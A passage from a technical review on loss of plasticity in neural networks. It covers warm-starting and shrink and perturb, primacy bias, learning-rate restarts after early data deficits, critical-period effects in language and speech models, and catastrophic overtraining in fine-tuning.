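When the second half of the images arrives, a warm-started network already classifies the first half correctly and confidently, so those images produce almost no gradient, while the new ones produce large gradients. Ash and Adams measured the gradients from the two halves separately and found a very large difference. A network with random weights hasn't been trained on either half, so the gradients from both start out similar in size.

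The imbalance can be large. Suppose a network classifies images into ten categories. For an old image, it gives the correct category a score of 8 and every other category 0, which makes the probability of the correct answer 0.997. For a new image, it gives a wrong category 8 and every other category, including the correct one, 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct category's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. That is 0.003 for the old image and almost 1 for the new one, or about 330 times as large.

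A warm-started network's early updates come almost entirely from the new images, and they change a solution the network learned without those images. Ash and Adams suggest that this imbalance keeps the network from learning as it would from random weights.

### Shrink and perturb

Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight once, just before training on the enlarged dataset:

w_new = λ w_old + noise

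Here λ is between 0 and 1. In practice the noise is a scaled-down copy of a freshly initialized network's weights, and *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the update in this form. If λ = 0.6 and the noise value is 0.004, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.304.

Shrinking makes a network less confident without necessarily changing its answers. In a network with L layers, ReLU units, no bias terms and no batch normalization, multiplying the weights by λ multiplies every score by λ^L. If the network in the example has three layers and λ is 0.6, the score of 8 falls to about 1.7. The highest-scoring category stays the same, but the gradient sizes become 0.62 for the old image and 0.93 for the new one.

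Ash and Adams tested the method by giving a ResNet 1,000 more CIFAR-10 images at a time and training it to convergence after each addition. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch every time, and it trained much faster. Smaller values of λ sometimes gave even better accuracy but took longer, because they discarded more of what the network had learned.

Adding noise without shrinking the weights was a poor substitute for doing both. In a separate comparison, a network trained from random weights reached 55.2% in 34 minutes, and a plain warm start reached 50.8% in 14 minutes. Adding enough noise to bring the warm-started network to 54.4% raised its training time to 165 minutes.

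Balanced gradients may not be the main reason that shrinking works. Ash and Adams also tried shrinking and perturbing only the last layer, which lowers the network's confidence and should raise the gradients from old images. These networks did no better than plain warm-started ones. Shrinking all the weights also makes later steps larger relative to the weights, which could explain part of the benefit. In a network whose outputs don't depend on the size of its weights, multiplying the weights by 0.6 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 2.8 for SGD, or by about 1.7 for Adam.

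A version of the method also helps train larger language models from smaller ones. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) placed the weights of a small trained model inside a larger one, filled the remaining positions with zeros, shrank the inherited weights to 40% of their original values and added noise. In models with up to 1.2 billion weights, this worked most reliably when the new model was about twice the size of the old one. The advantage over a random start was greatest in runs of up to 20 tokens per weight and shrank as training got longer. According to their fitted curves, training from scratch would eventually give better results.

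### Few images compared with blurred images

To compare early blur with early data scarcity, Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 first on either blurred images or only 1,000 sharp ones, then for 160 epochs on the full sharp dataset. Both first phases reduced final accuracy, but a long phase on 1,000 images reduced it noticeably more than blur did. It did so with far fewer training steps, since an epoch on 1,000 images has a fiftieth as many steps as an epoch on all 50,000. But 1,000 images are just 2% of the dataset, and a milder shortage might do less harm than blur.

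In both cases the network generalizes worse than a control, even though it later has all the good data the control needs. Both results also fit the idea that a network keeps an early solution because that solution partly works, as in the matrix completion experiments with too few known entries.

A network first trained on blurred images has to change its first-layer filters afterwards, because blurring removes the fine detail they would normally learn to detect. A small set of sharp images contains the same kinds of edges and textures as the full set, and nothing the network learned from it becomes wrong when more images arrive. Achille and colleagues found lasting harm only from deficits that altered the images' low-level statistics. Scarcity leaves those statistics unchanged and still does harm, so their rule cannot cover every early deficit. The harm probably occurs because a network can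 memorize a small set using features that work for few other images.

The warm-start gap is evidence of lasting harm from early training. It does not establish a critical period in the strict sense, because neither Pawlak nor Ash and Adams moved the phase with few images to a later point in training.

### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for example by making a simulated robot run. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The training set grows, as in the warm-start experiments, so the agent trains on its earliest experiences most often.

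Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. To demonstrate it, they let an agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those points. They then returned to the normal schedule of one update per time step, but after almost a million more time steps the agent had still not recovered.

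An agent that performs poorly also collects poor data, so its failure could come from the data instead of its weights. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with an agent that made nine updates per time step and performed badly. They gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, but the original agent could not do so.

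Their cure is to reset some or all of the layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers quickly. They measured typical performance as the average over the middle half of the scores:

| Tasks and algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Simulated robots, SAC | 501 | 656 |
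| Simulated robots from camera images, DrQ | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the agent trained heavily on each piece of data. They more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per time step, but made little difference on tasks the agent already learned well. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could not replace resets. Emptying the replay buffer as well as resetting the weights was very harmful, so the benefit depends on learning again from the old data.

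The 100,000 extra updates always came at the start, so this experiment did not test whether the same overtraining would do less harm later. The term "primacy bias" also covers more than one kind of failure. In some runs, the agent's estimates of future reward grew far too large, and ordinary training could not bring them back down. In others, the agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from those successes. Unlike the warm-started image classifiers, these agents failed to learn from their own training data.

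### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the two meanings of plasticity trainability (fitting new data) and generalizability (generalizing from it). Test accuracy alone cannot show which one a network has lost.

Dohare and colleagues' clearest example of lost trainability is a simulated ant that earns rewards for moving forwards. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the ant improved for about three million time steps and then got worse, although its surroundings never changed. By 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, or almost never active, and its weights had kept growing.

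Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly replaces a few of the least useful units during training. A unit's usefulness depends on how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so at first it does not affect the network's outputs. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. This eliminated the loss of accuracy, while shrink and perturb, applied in small amounts at every step, only reduced it.

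Warm-started classifiers generalize worse than classifiers trained from scratch, even when they remain trainable. Lee and colleagues found that modern networks still fit the full dataset almost perfectly after training on a small part of it. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster but did not improve test accuracy. Shrink and perturb improved test accuracy on all four datasets tested.

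They also developed a gentler kind of reset. A second copy of the network slowly follows a running average of the main network's weights, and every ten epochs the main network restarts from that copy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, warm-started networks trained this way ended up more accurate than networks trained from scratch. The method worked less well on Tiny ImageNet, where warm-starting had originally done more damage and shrink and perturb did better.

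How abruptly the data change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when one task changes gradually into the next. Most experiments switch tasks suddenly, so they may exaggerate the loss in practice. But networks can lose plasticity without an abrupt change, as the ant shows. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models with 5 to 314 million weights. Researchers held back Vietnamese as a test, and the models' ability to learn it eventually declined even when the mixture of other languages stayed the same throughout training. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline began.

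### Looking for a common cause

Researchers have proposed many internal signs of lost plasticity, including dormant units, large weights and features that vary too little, but none has proved reliable. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that every measure it tested rose with plasticity in some learning problems and fell as plasticity rose in others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) attributes this to several independent mechanisms that can each cause the loss, so fixing one leaves the others in place. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) uses constructed counterexamples to prove that some widely used measures fail to predict whether a network can still fit new data.

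The same measures do not explain the warm-start gap either. Lee and colleagues found no consistent relation between test accuracy and the size of the weights, the share of active units or the variety of features. However, *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) improved warm-started networks by scaling their weights down slightly at every training step. Weight size can affect accuracy without predicting it by itself, because its effect depends on the learning rate.

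Lyle and colleagues build their explanation on this relation. For a network whose outputs do not depend on the overall size of its weights, they define the effective learning rate of gradient descent as

η / ‖w‖²

If the weights double in size during the first phase, each later step has only a quarter of its former effect. When steps are this small, a network can enter what theorists call the lazy regime, in which it behaves almost like a linear model around its current weights w₀:

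f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀) then acts as a fixed set of features. The network can recombine them to fit the new images but does not learn better ones. This would explain why a warm-started network reaches full training accuracy and still generalizes poorly.

To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on the full dataset for another 70. They tracked which units each image activated and how similarly the network represented different images. These activation patterns and similarities changed less during the second phase in networks whose weights could grow freely than in networks with weights of fixed size, although the updates were about equally large. Raising the learning rate again when the new data arrived closed the gap in the networks with fixed-size weights. When they varied the learning rates of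 individual layers, the settings that left more units inactive had larger gaps. However, having relatively many inactive units did not reliably indicate a large gap in networks that had started on less data.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies the same explanation to language models trained with rewards for correct answers. A linear approximation around the pretrained weights closely matched the trained models' behaviour, and their internal features had hardly changed. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easier ones.

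Full control of the early data was possible only in a small network that learned handwritten digits. Some digits were much more common than others in the first phase, and in the second the network was rewarded mostly for recognizing the rare ones. The more uneven the first phase was, the fewer weights changed in the second and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. It eventually fit them perfectly, so the delay is not evidence of permanent damage. With prolonged training on the rare digits, the network got worse at the common ones, which is ordinary forgetting.

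## Whether early damage can be repaired

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training repairs the harm from early blur, but they never raised the learning rate again after switching a damaged network to sharp images. Pawlak reset the learning rate, which removed most of the harm from blur and completely closed the warm-start gap.

### Restarting the learning rate

The experiment used the original settings for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. Pawlak imitated the original blur with a pixelation filter from a standard set of image corruptions, extending its severity scale from five levels to nine.

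When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 when switching to the full sharp dataset, the network that had started on only 1,000 images matched one trained from scratch, and the network that had started on blurred images came close. Resetting to lower rates led to less recovery. Resetting to 0.001 widened the gap after 20 or 40 epochs of deficit, because the scheduled rates at those points were higher, at about 0.054 and 0.030 respectively. The learning rate could therefore improve or worsen the outcome even with the same images and number of epochs.

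A full restart also makes the comparison cleaner, because the damaged network then trains for the same 160 epochs as the control, at the same learning rates, and differs only in its starting weights. The small gap that remained after blur is therefore harm that the training schedule didn't cause.

### How little a falling rate leaves for recovery

After 100 epochs of deficit, the learning rate is 0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0048. The sharp images arrive when steps are about 21 times smaller than they were for the control, and the steps keep shrinking. Over the next 160 epochs, the learning rates add up to about 0.16. The control's add up to 3.3, and it gets through the first 0.16 in less than two epochs. The same calculation for other deficits gives:

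| Epochs of deficit | Learning rate at the switch | Reduction from 0.1 | Control epochs with the same total as the 160 clean epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.054 | 1.8 times | 25 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 3.4 times | 11 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 6.2 times | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 21 times | 1.6 |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 71 times | 0.5 |

The total only roughly measures how much a network can learn, because gradients vary in size and small late steps make useful refinements. But it shows that the networks did not have equal chances to change, even though each got 160 clean epochs.

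Restarting the learning rate schedule also strengthens weight decay. With Pawlak's settings, weight decay alone would shrink an old weight by about 48% over 160 epochs if the learning rate restarts at 0.1, but by only 3% if the schedule continues from epoch 100. Some of the repair may therefore come from shrinking old weights rather than from larger gradient steps, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

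### What the constant-rate experiments add

Achille and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant learning rate of 0.001, so a falling schedule isn't necessary for one. Summed over 160 epochs, that rate comes to 0.16, about the same as the total remaining in the falling schedule after 100 epochs of deficit. An undamaged network starting from random weights converges within that total. Small steps alone therefore can't explain why the damaged network does worse, and the features it learned from blurred images must be part of the cause.

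Training at a constant low learning rate doesn't test how hard it is to remove features learned early in training. The simplest reading of both sets of experiments is that small steps can build good features from random weights but often can't replace features that already partly work. Larger steps can replace most of them. On this reading, lasting damage requires both poor early training and small steps afterwards.

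Lyle and colleagues found more direct evidence that a network does not lose the ability to form new features merely through long training. They trained a small transformer on modular addition for up to several hundred thousand steps, at a learning rate too low for it to generalize. When they raised the rate far enough, it generalized. In one setup, raising it to 0.01 was enough, but raising it to 0.001 changed the network's features too little. The network had memorized correct examples rather than degraded ones, so the result is more about the effects of long training than about damage.

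### Recognizing faces

*A critical period for developing face recognition* goes further and treats the learning rate as a full explanation. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognize 50 people from about 37,000 photographs. During the deficit, the photographs were sharp only around the eyes or only around the mouth. The researchers started the learning rate at 0.01 and halved it whenever the loss on held-out images had not fallen for five epochs.

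Switching to whole, sharp faces at epoch 15 restored most of the accuracy. Switching at epoch 80, when the learning rate had dropped below 0.001, brought no improvement, and the network trained on mouths could even get worse. The researchers then tried to repair that network, either by raising the learning rate or by keeping it low and using distillation. Distillation trained the damaged network to match both the answers of an undamaged one and its average activity in each group of layers.

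| Training | Accuracy on whole faces |
|---|---|
| Whole sharp faces throughout | 87.32% |
| Sharp eyes only until epoch 15 | 85.67% |
| Sharp mouth only until epoch 15 | 84.66% |
| Sharp mouth only until epoch 80, then a rate of 0.001 | 80.53% |
| Sharp mouth only until epoch 80, then distillation | 80.76% |

The original learning rate of 0.01 worked best of those tested after epoch 80. Distillation did about as well as a rate of 0.001, but it requires an undamaged network with the same architecture, which could be used instead of the repaired one. Distillation is more useful as evidence that better training signals can partly make up for a smaller step size.

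The comparison of early and late switches doesn't control for how long the networks trained on whole faces. Every run stopped at epoch 150, so a network that switched at epoch 15 had 135 epochs of whole faces, while one that switched at epoch 80 had only 70. The comparison between learning rates avoids this problem because all those networks switched at epoch 80.

Even the highest rate left a trace of the deficit. The researchers used heatmaps to estimate how much each part of a face contributed to the network's answer. The eyes accounted for 34% of the total in the undamaged network and 23% in the mouth-trained one after its late switch. Restoring the rate to 0.01 raised the eyes' share only to 27%. On this evidence, the learning rate explains much but not all of the damage, though seventy epochs may have been too few for a full recovery.

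### Which corruptions do lasting harm

How much there is to repair depends on the kind of corruption. Pawlak compared 17 kinds at severity 5, with a learning rate that kept falling:

| Lasting loss of accuracy | Corruption in the first phase |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Under 2 points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost and snow; impulse noise |
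| Over 2 points | Pixelation, glass blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, Gaussian and speckle noise |

At a fixed learning rate, some of the harmless corruptions raised accuracy slightly, probably because they acted as data augmentation. The harmful ones mostly disturb the fine arrangement of pixels. Glass blur, for example, jumbles neighbouring pixels but leaves the overall scene recognizable. This narrows the original finding that only changes to low-level statistics cause a critical period, because brightness is also a low-level statistic and changing it did no harm.

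Stronger corruption did more harm, but the ranking of corruption types changed with severity. After 140 epochs of deficit at level 5, Gaussian noise was worse than pixelation or Gaussian blur, but at level 9 it was the least harmful of the three. Pawlak attributes this to the fine and medium detail that blur and pixelation remove. Strong enough noise should do less damage because it would hide the photograph completely. The network would then be in the same position as one trained on pure noise, which recovered better than one trained on blur.

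In another experiment, Pawlak degraded only the images of one, two or five of the ten categories. After training on clean images, the networks often mistook objects from the other categories for objects from the degraded ones, including when only one category had been degraded. With five degraded categories, the network also made the reverse mistake, but it showed no extra confusion among the categories that had always been clean.

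Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. If accuracy on one of ten equally common categories drops from 95% to 75%, the average falls by only two points. The network may also have learned a shortcut. If only the cat images were blurry, it may have learned to identify cats by their blurriness, and it then has to unlearn that rule as well as learn what sharp cats look like.

Pawlak concludes that learning rate restarts work less well for damage to a few categories, and warns that larger steps also alter the parts of the network that serve the undamaged categories. This is plausible, but the paper does not report accuracy with and without a restart for this kind of damage, so whether restarts fail here is still an open question.

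### What a repair costs

Whether early damage is permanent depends on the training recipe. The damage is permanent under a given recipe if a network trained that way on good data stops improving while it is still worse than an undamaged one. The recipe has to be specified because replacing the weights with random ones and retraining would remove any damage, while a learning rate of zero would preserve all of it. The original claim that the damage is permanent holds for the recipes that Achille and colleagues tested, at least as far as one can tell from 160 epochs of training, but not for networks in general.

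The more informative question is then how much training a repair takes. Pawlak's restart uses 160 clean epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1, the same as the control trained from random weights, so it saves no training time over starting again. Ash and Adams had found the same problem when they used high learning rates after a warm start. A restart could still be worthwhile if the network recovers in fewer epochs or keeps something useful from its first phase, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

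Repairs also temporarily lower performance. In the face-recognition study, a jump to 0.01 at epoch 80 initially lowered accuracy more than a jump to 0.001, but led to a better result later. That drop might be unacceptable in a system that has to stay in use while it learns.

The loss can also be lasting, because training steps large enough to replace bad features can replace good ones. In *A critical period for developing face recognition*, networks that had learned from images with sharp eyes were switched to images with only the mouth sharp. After a switch at epoch 15, the mouth accounted for 36% of the heatmap total and the eyes for 28%, and the networks came to resemble ones trained on mouths from the start. After a switch at epoch 80, the eyes still accounted for 38% and the mouth for 24%, so the later network was harder to correct but kept more of what it had learned.

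Nguyen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in language models trained with rewards for correct answers. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but prolonged training on them could make it forget how to solve easier ones. Anyone who judged a repair only by performance on the new data would miss this forgetting.

Lyle and colleagues tried to limit these drawbacks by raising the learning rate only when necessary. Their method holds the size of the weights fixed and treats a sudden change in the training loss as a sign that the data have changed. It then raises the learning rate and lets it fall again. In the warm-start experiment, this closed the gap without any information about when the new images arrived. Leaving out either the fixed weight size or the change detection made the results worse.

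Pawlak closed the warm-start gap without fixing the size of the weights, possibly because weight decay kept them from growing too much. A restart may also work less well after many changes in the data than after one, as in the long series of warm starts Dohare and colleagues tested.

Higher learning rates are riskier in reinforcement learning, where a network's mistakes affect the data it learns from next. Lyle and colleagues tested repeated restarts of the learning rate on agents that play Atari games. When the agents trained lightly on each piece of experience, their scores dropped after each restart but recovered faster than after a reset of the weights. When the agents trained heavily on each piece, restarts improved scores in several games but made training unstable in others, such as *Seaquest*. With heavy training, restarting the rate ten times early on and then keeping it constant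 gave much better results.

### Avoiding the damage in advance

Supplying good data while the learning rate is still high may be easier than repairing the damage later. This matters for language models because developers often save their best data for the end of training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text over the last 10% of training. One schedule kept the rate constant until that point and then lowered it. With the curated text, it gave the best average score of the four configurations, 38.10. The other schedule lowered the rate gradually along a cosine curve, and the curated text made its score slightly worse. The report suggests that the learning rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for the model to adapt, but does not test this explanation.

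*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested placement more directly by training several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best position was where a finished model had the lowest loss on the data it had seen at that point in training. With a learning rate that drops in steps, this could be well before the end. The finding concerns how to get the most from good data, not how to recover from bad data, but it is another reason not to judge a late phase by its number of examples alone.

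Harwani and Zheng propose a preventive method called Exposure Therapy, which mixes some of the later data into training from the start. In their main tests, they trained language models with one billion weights first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mostly on English. Each batch throughout training had a 30% chance of being replaced by one from a fixed sample of the English text. This lowered the final loss on English for all four starting materials, and also the combined loss on English and the starting material.

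Part of that gain probably comes from extra training on English, which made up 37.5% of all updates in these runs without the method and about 56% with it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that early English helps more than the same amount of English later. The total number of updates stayed the same, so the method needs almost no additional computation, but developers must know in advance what the model will need to learn and have some of the relevant data ready when training begins.

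## Critical period effects in language and speech models

Mixing later data into training from the start is a little like raising a child with two languages. People who begin a second language (L2) after early childhood usually end up less proficient in it, most noticeably in accent but also in grammar. A first language (L1) is much easier to lose in childhood than afterwards. Adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs, even if they stop hearing it. But Korean-born adults who had grown up in adoptive French families no longer recognized Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years before adoption.

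Older learners struggle more with a new language but also keep their old one, and both findings suggest that people lose plasticity as they grow up. Researchers disagree about whether brain maturation or learning itself causes this loss. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) sets out two strong claims that researchers can test with computer models. The strong innate claim is that only constraints built into the learner can explain critical period effects in language. The strong experiential claim is that every successful statistical learner will show these effects, because learning uses up plasticity.

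The experiential claim rests partly on early simulations with very small neural networks. Units in an untrained network mostly give intermediate outputs, so errors change their weights a lot. Training pushes the outputs towards the extremes, where even a large error changes the weights very little.

The innate claim would be false if even one general-purpose learner with no built-in stages showed the effects, and the experiential claim would be false if even one learner mastered its first language without showing them.

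### Five training orders

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of language model from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token of a text, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in hidden tokens. The text came from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, with about 600 million tokens per language. Each pair of languages consisted of English and either German or Finnish. In the main experiments, each phase lasted six epochs:

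| Training order | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| One language | English | New English text |
| Simultaneous | L1 and L2 in alternation | (a single phase) |
| Sequential | L1 | L2 |
| Sequential, L1 continued | L1 | L1 and L2 in alternation |
| Sequential, reduced plasticity | L1 | L2, with a penalty on changing the weights |

They measured how well the models predicted English text and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They also used GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks that involve some further training in English.

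Models that started English late learned it slightly better than models that trained on both languages from the beginning, whereas in people the early starters would have done better. When each phase lasted 48 epochs, the two groups of models did about equally well.

This comparison somewhat favours the models that started English late. They were tested right after training on English alone and did not have to retain their first language, while the models trained on both languages at once had to perform well in both. But RoBERTa models that started English late and kept training on their first language did even better, so losing the first language was not necessary for a good result, although these models trained for longer in total. In GPT-2, continued training on the first language made English performance worse.

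Models trained first on English lost almost all of it soon after switching to German or Finnish. In the longer runs, models trained first on German or Finnish for 48 epochs also lost those languages after switching to English. Continuing to train on the first language prevented the loss, but adult emigrants usually keep their first language without such practice.

The choice of first language made little difference. In a smaller experiment with 100 million tokens per language, GPT-2 predicted English text slightly better if its first language was closely related to English. Grammar scores followed no clear pattern, and starting with the programming language Java helped more than starting with most human languages.

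These results count against the strong experiential claim, provided the models qualify as successful learners. GPT-2 picked the grammatical sentence in about 75% of the BLiMP pairs, while people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time. The results are consistent with the innate claim but barely support it, because some other learner without built-in stages might still show the effects.

### Reducing plasticity on purpose

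Constantinescu and colleagues then used elastic weight consolidation to imitate a built-in loss of plasticity. After the first language, they added a penalty to the loss:

L(w) = L_new(w) + λ Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here L_new is the ordinary loss on the second language, w_i* is the value of weight i at the end of the first phase, and F_i is that weight's Fisher information, measured on the first language. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds λ to the loss if its Fisher information is 100, but only 0.01λ if it is 1. The model therefore learns the second language mainly by changing weights that hardly affect its performance on the first.

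This one change produced both human-like effects: the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well. Keeping the first language at the level of a model trained only on that language raised the loss on the second by about 1.5 nats, a very large amount for a language model. Training for 48 epochs did not help, because performance on the second language levelled off early.

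Unlike the damage from early blur, this shortfall follows directly from the loss function. A network that switches to sharp images has the same loss function as the control but fails to find an equally good solution. The penalty raises the loss for such a solution, so even perfect optimization would not reach it. Constantinescu and colleagues also chose λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages. The experiment shows that a single loss of plasticity is enough to produce both effects, but not that the brain loses plasticity in this way.

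### Speech models and the sounds of a second language

Children first encounter language as speech, and a late start is most obvious in a speaker's accent. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) therefore tested HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. During training, HuBERT predicts labels for short stretches of sound. These labels come from an earlier round of training.

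The models trained on recordings of adults talking to small children at home, with 106.5 hours per language for English and Japanese and 81.6 hours per language for English and French. Koga and colleagues saved ten copies of each first-language model at different points between 5,000 and 120,000 steps. They then trained every copy on the second language for another 120,000 steps, so the length of second-language training was the same whenever it began.

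The test used 2,214 sets of three short speech clips. For example, a model might get "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig". It passed if its representation of the third clip was closer to the first than to the second. All the tests were in English.

Both results were the opposite of the human pattern. Models that started English later generally told its sounds apart as well as or better than those that started earlier. When English came first, the models with the most English training tended to lose the most accuracy after switching to Japanese or French, while those with the least English training improved.

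The experimental design could have contributed to both results. The labels for the second phase came from the saved first-language model, so a longer first phase probably produced better labels as well as different starting weights. Models with little English training also had little English to forget, and further training on any speech may have helped them.

Models that started with Japanese or French never became as good at English as a model trained for 120,000 steps on English alone. This looks like early damage, but the shortfall was largest after the shortest first phases, and a closing critical period should make it grow with the length of the first phase. Koga and colleagues suspect that their three-round training procedure may be partly responsible.

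### Traces of a forgotten language

A language can disappear from a model's behaviour and still affect what the model learns later. Studies of international adoptees suggest something similar in people. Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearned Korean speech sounds unusually fast, even though they had no conscious memory of the language.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, imitated this experience with speech recognition models with 109 million weights. In each model, a 12-layer encoder processes the sound and a decoder turns the result into text. The models trained on English, French or German speech, with about 1,000 hours for each language. In most experiments, a model trained on its first language for 8,400 updates, enough for basic proficiency, and then switched abruptly to its second.

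The models that switched from German to French seemed to lose their German. Plantinga and colleagues measured this by connecting the encoder, as it trained on French, to the original German decoder, which predicted each token from the sound and the preceding text. German accuracy fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. The decoder scored 25.4% with shuffled sound, so by then it was relying almost entirely on the text. French accuracy rose to 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

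When training returned to German, these models needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy than models that had trained only on French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Most of the advantage therefore came from the earlier training on German rather than from having learned any two languages.

A skill can vanish in this way because it depends on every layer between the sound and the text. Suppose an early layer separates two German vowels, and a later layer uses the difference to tell two words apart. If French training changes the later layer, German recognition fails even though the early layer still separates the vowels. French training doesn't push the early layer to lose this distinction unless the distinction interferes with recognizing French, and it may even help. Relearning German then mostly requires repairing the later layers.

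The experiments support this explanation. In the lowest four encoder layers, a simple classifier could identify German speech sounds more accurately than it could in models trained only on French. When Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the two kinds of model, exchanging the lowest layers reduced the relearning advantage the most. Koga and colleagues had tested only the ninth layer of HuBERT, so they might have missed such a trace.

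Models that switched from German to French kept a small trace of German. Plantinga and colleagues compared how different models organized 500 German recordings, on a scale where 0% is the similarity between a French and a German model and 100% is the similarity between two models of the same language. The models that switched were about 8% more similar to German models than French-only models were. Models that had started with English were about 6% more similar, and the margins of error overlapped, so much of the trace may reflect what German and English have in common.

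A falling learning rate cannot explain why the early layers kept a trace of the first language. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual decrease late in training, and training on the first language ended while the rate was still rising from its low starting value. The trace therefore lasted through the highest learning rates of the run.

They describe the traces as critical period effects that arise from experience alone. However, they varied only how long the model trained on the first language, not when that training happened. The trace was usually largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then shrank slightly. To show that early exposure is special, they would have to insert the same amount of German in the middle of French training and find a weaker trace. The trace also did no measurable harm to French. The study therefore shows that early training has a lasting effect, but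 it does not show a critical period.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Developers also train most language models in phases. They pretrain a model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset for a particular use. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

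Copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights, were fine-tuned from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on examples of helpful answers, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse than the other at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard reasoning and knowledge tests. It performed at the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. A model with seven billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

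The checkpoints came from a single run, so those with more pretraining had also reached lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm to the models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model prevented this harm on some tasks but not others.

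They also explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features before weak ones. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But it also gives noise in the weights another way to disturb the output. If the network has d inputs and d outputs and the noise in each weight has variance γ², the added error is about 2dγ²σ. The net change in the noisy network's loss is then

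2dγ²σ − σ²

which is positive when σ is less than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 is worthwhile, but learning one of strength 0.3 makes the noisy network worse. The weak features come last, so beyond some point further pretraining does more harm than good once the weights change.

Later work links this sensitivity to the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined two larger models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. Estimated sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also increased at that point. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling rate rather than to the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence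 is correlational. The rate reached zero in all of Springer's small models, so its final value cannot explain the differences between them. However, the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, which may have given sharpness more time to grow.

Curvature matters because fine-tuning moves the weights away from a place where the pretraining loss is low. For a small move Δ, the increase in that loss is approximately

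½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. If fine-tuning moves two models equally far, the one with twice the curvature forgets about twice as much.

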